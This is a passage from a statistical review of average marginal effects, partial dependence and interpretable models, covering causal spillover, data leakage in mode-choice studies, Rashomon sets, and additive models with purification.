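The AME of a continuous covariate largely avoids extrapolation, but it can still be wrong if the model attributes one covariate's effect to another. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, call this "causal spillover" and measure it in several kinds of model.

The simulated data had 1,000 observations of five covariates. The true effects of x₁ and x₃ were 1, and those of the other three were 0. In one scenario all the covariates were independent, and in another x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. One of the models was an elastic net, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

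| Model | AMEs with independent covariates | AMEs with x₁ and x₂ correlated at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Neural network without regularisation | Nearly unbiased | Nearly unbiased |
| Boosted trees | Too small | Some spillover to x₂ |
| Elastic net | Too small | Some spillover to x₂ |
| Random forest | Too small | Most spillover to x₂ |

The middle column shows ordinary shrinkage, which can occur even when the covariates are uncorrelated. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) considers an outcome that is a sum of independent covariates, and approximates a random forest's prediction as c times the true sum, where c is at most 1. Every slope therefore shrinks by the same factor.

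Spillover in a random forest comes from the random selection of covariates at each test. When x₁ isn't available, the algorithm splits on x₂, which is the next best predictor. A simplified ensemble shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the outcome is x₁, half the trees can use only x₁ and the other half only x₂. With plenty of data, the first half predict x₁ and the second half predict 0.9x₂. The average is

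0.5x₁ + 0.45x₂

so the AMEs are 0.5 and 0.45 instead of 1 and 0. Yet this ensemble still explains 95% of the variance of the outcome. In a real forest the selection changes at every test, so x₁ is rarely missing from a whole tree and the spillover should be smaller.

The elastic net spreads effects for a different reason. Its penalty includes the sum of squared coefficients. A coefficient of 1 on x₁ alone adds 1 to this sum, while coefficients of 0.5 on both x₁ and x₂ add only 0.5 and give similar predictions.

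Pichler and Hartig's neural network had no such penalty, and all the covariates were available throughout training. Nothing in the procedure favored using x₂, so with enough training the network could approach the least-squares answer, but this can take a long time. For example, suppose a linear model with coefficients b₁ and b₂ is trained by gradient descent (the step-by-step method behind neural networks) on an outcome equal to x₁. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the error in b₁ + b₂ shrinks 19 times as fast as the error in b₁ − b₂. Starting from zero, the model therefore soon reaches coefficients of about 0.5 and 0.5, which explain 95% of the variance. It approaches 1 and 0 only much later.

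Pichler and Hartig found that both their networks and boosting needed far more steps to separate the covariates than to predict reasonably well. When they boosted simple linear models, the early steps attributed part of the weaker covariate's effect to the stronger, correlated one, and later steps gradually corrected this. An analyst who stops training as soon as the prediction error levels off may therefore stop too early to estimate the effects accurately. At a correlation of 0.99, even their unregularised network failed to separate the covariates. They suggest that more observations or longer training might help.

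Dropout removed much of the network's advantage. This common form of regularisation switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. When that share was 30%, the biases were similar to those of the random forest and the elastic net. Pichler and Hartig attribute this to dropout also hiding some effects during training, so that other covariates take their place. Most networks used in practice have some regularisation, so the nearly unbiased result is closer to a best case than to what an analyst should expect.

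The simulations also tested whether the models could recover an interaction between x₁ and x₂. The unregularised network again had the smallest bias among the black-box models, and correlation increased the bias of all of them. A linear regression that included the product term was unbiased, but it required the analyst to specify that term, which the black-box models did not.

### Tuning for prediction and tuning for effects

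Spillover hardly affects prediction error as long as x₁ and x₂ remain correlated, so settings that allow more spillover can still predict well. For example, limiting the covariates available at each split makes the trees in a forest less alike, so averaging cancels more of their noise. This may improve the predictions while making the estimated effects less accurate.

Pichler and Hartig looked for this conflict in datasets with 100 weakly correlated covariates and as few as 50 observations. For each algorithm they drew 1,000 random combinations of settings, fitted each to 20 simulated datasets, and recorded the errors in the predictions and in the estimate of an AME whose true value was 1. The best settings for prediction and for estimating the AME differed, notably in the number of covariates available at each split in a random forest, but the differences were small. Pichler and Hartig find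 this reassuring because with real data an analyst can tune only for prediction.

This may be too optimistic for data with stronger correlations, where more spillover is possible. In Heiß and colleagues' correlated setting, the XGBoost model tuned for prediction did not consistently have better PD curves than the overfitted one. With 10,000 observations, the held-out error for x₁ was 0.18 for the tuned model and 0.10 for the overfitted model, while for x₂ it was 0.12 for the tuned model and 0.27 for the overfitted model.

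Regularisation is still necessary when data are scarce. With 50 observations and 100 covariates, ordinary linear regression can't estimate the effects. Every black-box model in Pichler and Hartig's test underestimated the true effect of 1. The random forest was the most biased, and the network and the elastic net were the least. All the simulated effects were linear, which favoured the elastic net.

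Errors in the estimated effects make predictions worse once the correlations between covariates change. Pichler and Hartig simulated a study of lung cancer in which smoking and diet were correlated because financial hardship, which the study didn't record, influenced both. A third covariate, lung volume, was a collider (a variable with two or more causes), and holding it fixed distorted the estimated effect of smoking. Models that included lung volume predicted slightly better than models without it in a second observational study, but worse in a simulated randomised trial, where the old correlations no longer held. Pichler and Hartig knew which covariate to leave out because they had written the causal structure themselves.

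### Choosing where to query the model

The studies above test how well PD, ALE and the AME work as they stand. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, treat the method itself as a design choice, like choosing which doses to test in an experiment. To estimate how a prediction changes across one interval of x, an analyst must choose which observations to use and where to compute predictions around each one.

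| Method | Observations used for an interval | Where the model is queried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PD | All | At both edges of the interval |
| ALE | Those inside the interval | At both edges of the interval |
| DALE, a variant of ALE | Those inside the interval | At the observation itself, using the derivative |
| A2D2E, their proposal | Those inside the interval | At the corners of a small cube around the observation |

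A2D2E estimates the slope at an observation as the average prediction at the corners with higher x, minus the average at the corners with lower x, divided by the cube's width δ. With two covariates the cube is a square, and the slope is

[f(x + δ/2, z + δ/2) + f(x + δ/2, z − δ/2) − f(x − δ/2, z + δ/2) − f(x − δ/2, z − δ/2)] / 2δ

The rest of the calculation is the same as for ALE, and with enough data and narrow intervals the two methods give the same curve. The method uses the corners of the cube because of a result in experimental design that no other set of points within the cube gives more precise slopes if the model is roughly linear near the observation and its departures from linearity behave like random noise. Unlike DALE, the method doesn't need a derivative, so it also works for tree ensembles.

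The main drawback is that the number of corners doubles with every covariate, so each observation needs 256 predictions with 8 covariates and more than a million with 20. The same predictions can be used for every covariate's curve, which helps when there are only a few covariates.

Chang and Chang tested A2D2E on six functions with two to eight covariates. All were additive, so PD and ALE had the same true curve. The fitted model was k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar training observations and is therefore unreliable far from the data. PD was the most accurate method for all six functions when the covariates were independent. A2D2E was the most accurate for four of the six under what they call "low dependence" and for five under "high dependence". It had a smaller average error than ALE in all 18 comparisons. The dependence labels are misleading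 because the design implies correlations between x₁ and the other covariates of about 0.94 in the "low" setting and 0.99 in the "high" one. The study therefore doesn't cover the moderate correlations common in real data.

Some of the most accurate curves were also poor in absolute terms. For one function, in which x₁ has a much larger effect than the other three covariates, the average error under high dependence was 1.90 for PD, 1.60 for ALE and 1.52 for A2D2E. A flat line for every covariate would have an error of about 1.57. An observation's nearest neighbours are similar in all four covariates, so the model can't separate the covariates' effects, and part of the effect of x₁ probably appears in the curves for the others. Better query points can't correct this, because the error is in the model.

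The choice of query points matters more when the function is steep just outside the data. In another test, Chang and Chang queried a known function of this kind directly instead of a model. With five intervals, the error was 10.0 for ALE and 1.6 for both DALE and A2D2E. With 40 intervals, all three had an error of about 5.0. The advantage of DALE and A2D2E over ALE therefore depends on wide intervals, and A2D2E was hardly better than DALE when a derivative was available.

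Chang and Chang say that no reliable benchmark exists for correlated covariates that also interact, because the true curve depends on how the effect is defined. They compare the methods with the curve for independent covariates and admit that this is unfair. Heiß and colleagues use a separate true curve for each method, which seems better. This shows how accurately a method estimates its own target, but not which target an analyst should want.

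### Larger simulations and untested conditions

Newer simulations with more covariates suggest that interactions remain difficult to recover. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026) studies causal forests, which are random forests adapted to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people. In its simulation of 10,000 observations, the effect depended on two covariates and their interaction, and 18 irrelevant covariates had a correlation of 0.5 with both. Three methods predicted the treatment effect about equally well, but when the researchers split the predictions into main effects and an interaction, the best method recovered the interaction with an R² of only 0.40, and the other two with 0.35. In the best method, the components for the irrelevant covariates together had only 3% of the variance of the real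 ones.

A large sample doesn't always remove the bias either. In *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025), XGBoost's estimate of one covariate's importance was still biased after training on 50,000 observations when several covariates were correlated. The bias disappeared in the other scenarios. The measure depends on how predictions change when the covariate takes other values. As with PD, some of the resulting combinations of covariate values lie where data are scarce, and there XGBoost may give almost the same prediction as it did for the original values.

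Even 20 covariates are few compared with the 57 in the spam data. The choice of function also affects which model performs best. Pichler and Hartig's main comparison has only linear effects, which suits linear regression, and Heiß and colleagues' correlated function suits an additive model with pairwise terms. Except in the lung-cancer example, the simulated data include every covariate that affects the outcome, so hidden confounding can't make the population effect differ from the causal effect.

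## Regression and machine learning fitted to the same real data

With real data, researchers can only compare one fitted model with another. Regression is the usual benchmark because its coefficients are familiar and earlier studies have often estimated them. If a black-box model's marginal effects match the coefficients, the result at least doesn't depend on the choice of model. A mismatch is harder to interpret because the regression may have the wrong functional form, the black-box model may attribute effects to the wrong covariates, or the two numbers may measure different quantities.

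### House prices in Ames, Iowa

Economists at the Federal Reserve made this comparison with 2,874 house sales in Ames between 2006 and 2010. Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, predicted the logarithm of the price from floor space, age, lot size, neighbourhood and other characteristics. They use the slope of the PD curve in place of a regression coefficient, and obtain its uncertainty from a bootstrap:

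1. Draw a dataset of the original size from the sales, with replacement.
2. Refit the model to it.
3. Compute the PD curve on an evenly spaced grid and take its slope at each point.
4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the slopes as a confidence interval.

For a linear regression, this procedure reproduces the standard regression table. The figures below are approximate percentage changes in price.

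| Change | Coefficient and PD slope | Standard error, usual formula | Standard error, bootstrap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 more square feet of floor space | 2.35 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| One more year of age | −0.24 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 more square feet of land | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| One more fireplace | 6.1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| One more bathroom | 9.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The coefficients had to match, as they do for any linear model. The standard errors could have differed, but they are close.

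The bathroom figure is misleading. The regression also includes the product of the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a coefficient of −1.5%. The PD calculation changes the number of bathrooms but not this product, which is impossible in a real house. In a three-bedroom house, another bathroom raises the predicted price by 9.1 − 3 × 1.5 = 4.6%. Cook and colleagues warn that such cases need an adjustment. An analyst can avoid the problem by recomputing the product whenever either number changes.

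The black-box models predicted new sales about as well as the regression did:

| Model | R² on the training data | R² in ten-fold cross-validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Boosted trees | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| Random forest | 0.979 | 0.841 |
| Support vector machine | 0.914 | 0.839 |
| Neural network | 0.887 | 0.808 |

Accuracy is therefore no reason to give up the regression here, but the other models also show how each effect changes as its variable increases. In the support vector machine, the value of extra floor space rises with the size of the house until about 2,000 square feet, where another 100 square feet adds 2.5% to the price. It then declines, and is close to zero above 5,000 square feet. Another year of age lowers the price of a house less than 25 years old by about 0.4%, but the effect fades to zero at around 80 years. Past about 110 years,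 another year adds 0.1% to 0.2%. Earlier housing research had also found that the effect of age is nonlinear. An analyst could add a squared term for age to the regression, but would have to anticipate the nonlinearity.

These curves are less reliable at the ends than in the middle. Few houses in Ames are larger than 5,000 square feet, and a support vector machine with the common radial kernel predicts the same value everywhere far from its training data. If Cook and colleagues used that kernel, the slope would shrink to zero for very large houses, regardless of how much buyers would pay for the extra space.

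The slopes of the tree ensembles are almost unreadable. They spike at the thresholds, so the vertical axis in the plots for floor space has to cover a range about 17 times as wide as for the smooth models. A coarser grid makes the curve easier to read but may hide where the price changes. For trees, Cook and colleagues recommend reading the PD curve itself. In both ensembles, the predicted price falls steeply until a house is about 35 years old and only slightly after that, which broadly agrees with the support vector machine.

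### Equal accuracy, different use of age

The agreement is weaker when Cook and colleagues measure how much each model relies on age. They average Shapley values the way PD averages predictions. In the boosted trees, including age adds about 15% to the price of the newest houses and takes about 20% off houses more than 80 years old. The corresponding curve for the support vector machine is nearly flat. By this measure, age accounts for up to half of the boosted model's output but 5% to 10% of the support vector machine's, even though the two models' cross-validated R² differs by only 0.003.

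The flat curve is also hard to reconcile with the support vector machine's own PD slopes, which add up to a fall of roughly 20% over a house's first 80 years. The model's bootstrap intervals for the Shapley curves were wide. Cook and colleagues suggest that more careful tuning might have helped, and that there may not be enough data yet when several flexible methods don't converge on a similar shape. Spillover is another possible cause, because age is probably correlated with neighbourhood and garage size.

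A narrow bootstrap interval doesn't rule out a bias that all the refitted models share. An earlier version of the paper, *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values* (Cook, Gupton and colleagues, 2021), includes a test on simulated data with four independent covariates and 3,000 observations. When the true slope was 1, linear regression estimated 1.02 and boosted trees averaged 0.62. When it was 10, the estimates were 10.02 and 8.68. The boosted model's slopes were too small mainly near the ends of each covariate's range, where the data are sparse. Part of the shortfall comes from averaging over an evenly spaced grid, which gives those ends too much weight.

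### Boise in 2019 and 2021

Cook and colleagues then used the same tools to compare sales from 2019 and 2021 in the two counties around Boise, Idaho, a city that attracted many people from expensive cities during the COVID-19 pandemic. They fitted separate models for each year. Here the black-box models did predict better than regression. In 2019 the out-of-sample R² was 0.747 for regression, 0.751 for a neural network and 0.828 for boosted trees. In 2021 it was 0.718, 0.786 and 0.792, respectively.

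Most effects were similar in the two years, with two exceptions:

- **Lot size.** On lots smaller than a quarter of an acre, extra land had no effect or a negative one in the boosted model for 2019, but a positive effect in the model for 2021. The neural networks also showed a larger effect in 2021 for lots of about this size.
- **Year of construction.** In 2019, newer houses commanded a growing premium. In 2021, the premium stopped growing among recently built houses.

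Both kinds of model show the premium on new houses levelling off, but they differ on the construction year at which this starts. The neural networks for 2019 and 2021 diverge for houses built after about 1980, and the boosted models only for houses built after about 2010. A brand-new house cost 20% more than a similar one from 2010 in the boosted model for 2019, but about the same or slightly less in the one for 2021. The direction of the change therefore seems more certain than its size or the construction year at which it starts.

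The models also differ on the importance of lot size, whose share of the output rose in the boosted model but not in the neural network. Cook and colleagues think this is because boosting has to select among correlated covariates, while a network can spread a small change over many of them.

The paper interprets the results as a change in buyers' preferences and suggests that buyers in 2021 may have planned to renovate. The models aren't enough to confirm this, because unrecorded differences between the houses sold in 2019 and those sold in 2021, such as the quality of new construction, could also have changed the curves.

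### Commuting choices in Ann Arbor

An older transport study, *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2018), is more useful for the size of effects because it reports them in a table. The researchers surveyed 1,163 staff and students at the University of Michigan about a proposed transit system that combined frequent buses with on-demand shuttles. Each person chose between driving, walking, cycling and transit for seven versions of the service, which gave 8,141 answers.

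The standard model for such choices is the multinomial logit, which extends logistic regression to more than two options. A mixed logit also lets some coefficients vary between people. Zhao and colleagues compared both with seven machine-learning models. In ten-fold cross-validation, the random forest predicted 85.6% of choices correctly and the multinomial logit 64.7%.

They then calculated AMEs for the logits, the forest and a neural network. The table shows the change in transit's share of trips, in percentage points, and the elasticity, which is the percentage change in that share for each 1% increase in travel time. The last column excludes people whom the change in travel time would have moved outside the range of the data.

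| Change in the transit service | Multinomial logit | Mixed logit | Neural network | Random forest | Random forest, within range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more minute of waiting | −2.93 | −2.96 | −0.58 | −0.83 | −1.16 |
| One more transfer | −10.69 | −11.66 | −6.27 | −4.60 | −5.10 |
| One more pickup on the way | −8.13 | −7.74 | −2.54 | −2.08 | −3.41 |
| One more minute of travel | −1.94 | −0.87 | −2.45 | −1.63 | −1.63 |
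| Elasticity for travel time | −0.89 | −0.49 | −1.28 | −1.07 | −1.08 |

Every effect is negative, as one would expect when a service gets worse, but their sizes differ. The effect of waiting is five times as large in the logits as in the neural network. A difference in accuracy can't explain this gap, because the network predicted 64.6% of choices correctly, almost exactly the same as the multinomial logit.

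Zhao and colleagues didn't know the true effects, so they compared their estimates with those of earlier studies. Dividing each effect by the effect of a minute of travel expresses it in minutes of travel. A transfer is then as bad as 5.5 minutes of travel in the multinomial logit, 13.4 in the mixed logit, 2.6 in the neural network and 3.1 in the forest. A minute of waiting is as bad as 1.5, 3.4, 0.2 and 0.7 minutes of travel, respectively. Earlier studies generally put a transfer at more than 5 minutes and a minute of waiting at slightly more than a minute of travel, so the multinomial logit comes closest. Zhao and colleagues argue that the forest could still be right, because people could book the new service by app and wait at home. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

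The forest was more useful for finding the shapes of effects. In its PD curves, people hardly responded to differences in travel time below 10 minutes or above 25, and the first extra pickup deterred more people than the second. When Zhao and colleagues gave the logits separate slopes for such ranges, the models fitted better and the new coefficients largely matched the forest's curves. This supports the shapes more strongly than the curves alone did, although the evidence comes from the same survey.

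### Seven answers from each person

The forest's large lead in accuracy is doubtful because Zhao and colleagues randomly split answers, not people, between the training and test data. Each person gave seven answers, and the chance that none of the other six was in the training data for a given held-out answer is about one in a million. A person's income, current way of commuting and walking time to work stay the same across the seven scenarios, and together they nearly identify the person. A flexible model can therefore learn what each person usually chooses and predict that choice for the held-out answers, a problem known as data leakage. Zhao and colleagues mention both ways of splitting and say they followed common practice.

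Hillel (2020), in *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers for mode choice prediction*, measured the effect of this practice on studies of travel diaries, in which people record all their trips. In a review of earlier research, all 13 machine-learning studies that used complete diaries had split the data by trip. Hillel repeated one of them, which used Dutch data, with both kinds of split:

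| Model | Accuracy, split by trip | Accuracy, split by person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.578 | 0.577 |
| Neural network | 0.613 | 0.609 |
| Boosted trees | 0.814 | 0.614 |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 0.452 |
| Random forest | 0.914 | 0.583 |

The forest's lead over logistic regression shrank from 34 percentage points to less than 1. The original researchers had also copied some trips to balance the four modes of travel, which probably made the leak worse. When Hillel repeated a second study, the forest's accuracy fell from 0.879 to 0.663. Removing covariates that nobody could know before the trip, such as its recorded duration, lowered the accuracy further to 0.611.

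The Ann Arbor results follow the same pattern as the split-by-trip column. The logit and the neural network both reach about 65%, the support vector machine 77%, and the forest and boosted trees about 85%. Diaries contain many repeated trips, so the Dutch figures don't apply directly to surveys of hypothetical choices. But Desta (2025), in *Evaluating The Chances & Risks of Machine Learning in Predicting Mode Choice*, found the same problem in such a survey, where accuracy dropped by more than 15% on people who were not in the training data.

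The leak doesn't change how the marginal effects are calculated, but it removes the main reason to prefer the forest's effects to the logit's. It may also help explain why the forest's effects are small. A forest that has isolated one person's answers has at most seven answers to use in estimating how that person responds to a longer wait.

Leakage is common well beyond transport. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) finds that leakage considerably exaggerates accuracy in data that follow the same units over time, and that data from neighbouring counties can leak information about one another. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a running survey by Kapoor and Narayanan now lists 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

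### Recent comparisons

Newer studies also tend to find more agreement on the sign of an effect than on its size. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which the signs of a random forest's Shapley values largely matched those of the regression coefficients. Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, used ALE to find which covariates mattered most for predicting how much share prices fluctuate. The leading covariates were broadly the same across their models, but their order differed.

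In economics, *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias* (2026) compares conventional regressions with DREAM, an estimator that uses machine learning and allows effects to vary. DREAM's estimates differed significantly from those of ordinary regression 32% of the time, and from those of Poisson regression 38% of the time in one comparison. Of the estimates that differed, 13 were larger in absolute value with DREAM, 4 were smaller and 2 had the opposite sign.

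Some of these differences are not evidence of error, because the two methods estimate different quantities. A regression on the logarithm of income measures changes in average log income, while DREAM targets the proportional change in average income. These can diverge if a covariate also affects how unequal incomes are. But the study treats DREAM estimates above 5 in absolute value as probable signs of instability in the machine-learning step and excludes them from its preferred comparison. An analyst would therefore need to check both the target and the fit before attributing a large gap to a flaw in the regression.

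A reversed sign can also reflect a real pattern. In *DeepLogit* (2025), two neural networks predicted that passengers on trips under 40 minutes were more likely to choose an option if it took longer, while other models gave the expected negative effect. *DeepLogit* attributes this to some passengers stretching their journeys to use a 45-minute window for free transfers. If so, the networks' predictions are correct for these passengers, but an operator who slowed down every short trip would still lose customers.

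Some researchers prevent such results by forcing the slopes to have the expected sign. In *Functional effects models* (2025), another transport study, this constraint pushed some slopes towards zero for most people. Because the analyst imposed the signs, a constrained model's agreement with theory is not evidence for the theory. In the same study, models with nonlinear effects differed most from linear ones on continuous covariates such as travel time, where a single coefficient leaves out the most detail.

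### Many models that predict equally well

Comparing two models may understate the problem, since dozens of others might predict just as well. Statisticians call a collection of nearly equally accurate models a Rashomon set. Near-ties are easy to find. For example, in *Predicting mental health risk in adolescents using interpretable machine learning*, boosted trees ranked a randomly chosen at-risk adolescent above one not at risk with probability 0.806, compared with 0.805 for logistic regression.

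Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, looked for these sets in 35 public datasets. An automated program trained up to about 20 models on each dataset, and they kept the models whose error was within 5% of the lowest. They averaged the PD curves of these models, computed a 95% interval for the average, and measured the share of the best model's curve that lay inside the interval. The share was less than 70% in most cases. In three house-price datasets, it was 27% for California, 41% for King County and 47% for Miami.

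These percentages exaggerate the disagreement, because an interval for an average gets narrower as more models enter it. With 21 models, it extends only about 0.43 standard deviations to either side, so an ordinary curve would lie inside it about a third of the time. With two models, it runs from one curve to the other and so contains both. Coverage was at least 96% in the datasets where Cavus and colleagues report just two qualifying models. The narrowing of the interval must therefore explain part of their finding that coverage falls as more of the models qualify. California still looks unusual, because with the six models that qualified there, an ordinary curve would lie inside the interval about 58% of the time.

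The direction of the curves is better evidence. In a dataset on forest fires, 21 of 22 models qualified for the set of near-best models. As temperature rose, the best model's prediction fell slightly, while the set's average prediction rose clearly. An analyst who kept only the best model would have reported the opposite of the effect that most of the set probably shows. When almost all models perform about equally well, the covariates may contain little information about the outcome, in which case no single model's curve deserves much confidence.

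Agreement between models also has limits as evidence, especially when the models are similar. Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, trained 100 random forests on bootstrap samples of a Brazilian online survey with 34,646 respondents. They treat a PD curve that is consistent across the forests as strong evidence of a stable feature of the population. But all 100 forests use the same algorithm and resample the same respondents, so they can share a bias. Agreement between a regression and a forest is more convincing, because their errors usually have different causes.

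Even then, the agreement concerns the population effect at most. In the Brazilian data, predicted risk peaked among people who answered in the early morning. Anxiety can keep people awake, so their symptoms may be why they answered at that hour. Any model that predicts well from these data would probably show the same peak.

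## Models that are interpretable by design

A linear regression predicted house prices in Ames about as well as any of the black-box models, so an analyst could read its coefficients directly instead of computing marginal effects. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this should be the normal practice in criminal justice, medicine and other fields where a wrong prediction can do serious harm.

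### Imitations and summaries

Rudin treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and a reader may not know which cases those are.

An imitation can also reproduce the predictions while relying on different covariates. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the commercial score of reoffending risk that US courts use. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race among its covariates, and claimed that they depend on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and Rudin thinks COMPAS may use those two covariates nonlinearly and not use race.

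The marginal effect f(x + h, z) − f(x, z) is calculated from the black box's own predictions, so unlike an imitation of the model, it is always consistent with them. If race is not an input to a model, changing a defendant's race doesn't change the prediction, so the marginal effect of race is exactly zero. Calculating this effect would have avoided the error Rudin describes, but that requires access to the model, and COMPAS is proprietary.

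Rudin partly concedes the point, writing that many supposed explanations are "summary statistics of predictions" and that calling them summaries or trends would be less misleading. Average marginal effects (AMEs) and partial dependence (PD) curves fit that description.

Rudin's other objection, that an explanation may leave out too much, does apply to marginal effects. An AME of zero for x can be correct both for f = x·z and for a model that ignores x. An analyst can report more effects, and every possible marginal effect together with one prediction would be enough to reconstruct the whole model, but that list would be as hard to read as the model.

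Readers can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. She reports that a three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone who reads that model can see that its rules don't use the current offence.

### Interactions in a logistic regression

A model with few parameters can still be hard to interpret. For example, suppose a logistic regression has two yes-or-no covariates, coefficients of 1, an intercept of 0 and no product term. The predicted probability is 0.500 if both covariates are 0, 0.731 if one of them is 1, and 0.881 if both are. Each covariate alone adds 0.231, but together they add only 0.381, which is 0.081 less than the sum of their separate effects (0.462).

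The slope example showed that the effect of one covariate depends on a person's starting probability. The same curvature produces an interaction on the probability scale, even if the formula has no interaction term. The economists Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton drew attention to this problem in 2003. The table adds two variations.

| Intercept | Coefficient on the product | Effect of either covariate alone | Effect of both | Joint effect minus the sum |
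| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.381 | −0.081 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.222 | +0.078 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.424 | −0.038 |

In the second row, only the intercept has changed, but the interaction has switched from negative to positive. In the third, the covariates still weaken each other's effects on the probability scale, even though the product term has a positive coefficient, which many readers would take to mean that they reinforce each other. The interaction on that scale would stay negative until the coefficient reached about 1.23.

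The log-odds interpretation is also correct, and on that scale the first two models have no interaction. But a hospital needs probabilities to estimate how many patients will fall ill. To measure the interaction on the probability scale, an analyst has to compute the four predictions and compare them. This is a marginal-effects calculation, which the models' interpretable design was supposed to make unnecessary.

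### Coefficients when the form is wrong

A coefficient is harder to interpret if the formula doesn't match the population. In a linear regression, least squares then estimates the linear function that comes closest, on average, to the true conditional mean, so the coefficient depends on where the data lie. For example, if the true mean is x², the coefficient is 1 when the observed values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 4 when they are spread evenly between 1 and 3. Two studies of the same relationship could therefore report very different coefficients without any error in calculation.

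A wrong form for one covariate can also create a false effect of another. Let z be standard normal, let x = z² + e, where e is independent noise with a variance of 2, and let the outcome be exactly z². Once z is known, x makes no difference. Now regress the outcome on x and z:

- z² is uncorrelated with z, so z gets a coefficient of 0.
- The covariance of x with z² is 2 and the variance of x is 4, so x gets a coefficient of 2/4 = 0.5.

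The regression is easy to read, but it attributes the whole effect to the wrong covariate, and more data wouldn't correct this. A flexible model that learned the parabola in z could predict the outcome without x, and the AME of x would be close to zero. Rudin's case for readable models is strongest when the aim is to know what the model does. A readable model can still get the population effect wrong if its formula is wrong.

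### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model avoids this particular mistake by replacing each straight line with a curve:

prediction = b₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ)

For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum gives the log-odds. The curves are usually splines, which are smooth curves made by joining short pieces. The classic fitting method is backfitting:

1. Set b₀ to the average outcome and start with every curve flat.
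2. For the first covariate, subtract b₀ and all the other curves from the outcomes, and fit a smooth curve to what remains.
3. Do the same for each of the other covariates in turn.
4. Repeat the whole cycle until the curves stop changing.

Newer software usually fits all the curves at once, with a penalty on roughness that stops them from following the noise.

Marginal effects are simple in such a model, because f(x + h, z) − f(x, z) = g(x + h) − g(x) whatever the value of z. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is true only of the log-odds, and the problem that Ai and Norton described returns on the probability scale.

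A purely additive model can't represent interactions. Many versions therefore add pairwise terms such as g₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a reader can view as a heat map.

### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model made of small decision trees. Ordinary boosting lets each tree use any covariates, which is why the resulting ensemble is a black box. An EBM allows only one covariate per tree at first:

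1. Start with a constant prediction.
2. Fit a small tree to the current errors, using only the first covariate, and add a small fraction of its output to the prediction.
3. Move to the second covariate, then the third, and so on, and go back to the first after the last. Continue for many rounds.
4. Add up all the trees that used the same covariate. Their sum is a step function, which serves as that covariate's curve.
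5. Keep the curves fixed and rank all pairs of covariates by how much a simple two-way split would reduce the remaining errors.
6. Choose the best few pairs and boost again, with trees that use both covariates of a pair.

Because each update is small, two correlated covariates tend to share an effect regardless of their order in the cycle. Spillover can therefore occur even in a model whose curves are all visible.

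The curves can be hard to interpret. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pairwise terms of EBMs and similar models often have contours too irregular and local fluctuations too sharp for any practitioner to check them against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each pairwise term to a simple hill-like shape. On six benchmark datasets, its accuracy was comparable to that of standard additive models and approached that of models with unrestricted pairwise terms.

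### Main effects depend on a convention

Pairwise terms cause a further problem, because a main effect can be moved into an interaction, or out of it, without changing any prediction. Suppose a patient recovers only after taking both drug A and drug B. With x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 for patients who take A and B, and 0 for others, the model is f = x₁x₂. Here are three ways to write it:

| Version | Constant | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Interaction |
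| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All in the interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | x₁x₂ |
| Credit to A | 0 | x₁ | 0 | −x₁(1 − x₂) |
| Purified | 0.25 | 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) | 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) | (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) |

The three versions make identical predictions, but a reader who looks only at the main effect of drug A would conclude that it does nothing in the first version, adds 1 in the second and adds 0.5 in the third.

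Purification settles the matter by leaving in the interaction only what main effects can't express:

1. Write the interaction as a table, with a row for each value of x₁ and a column for each value of x₂.
2. Average each row, weighting each cell by its number of observations. Subtract this average from the row and add it to the main effect of x₁.
3. Do the same with the columns and the main effect of x₂.
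4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
5. Move the average of each main effect into the constant.

Purification gives the third version above if half the patients take each drug, independently of the other. If 90% took drug B, the purified effect of A would be 0.9 instead of 0.5, although the drugs would work as before. When the covariates are independent, purification gives the functional decomposition described earlier.

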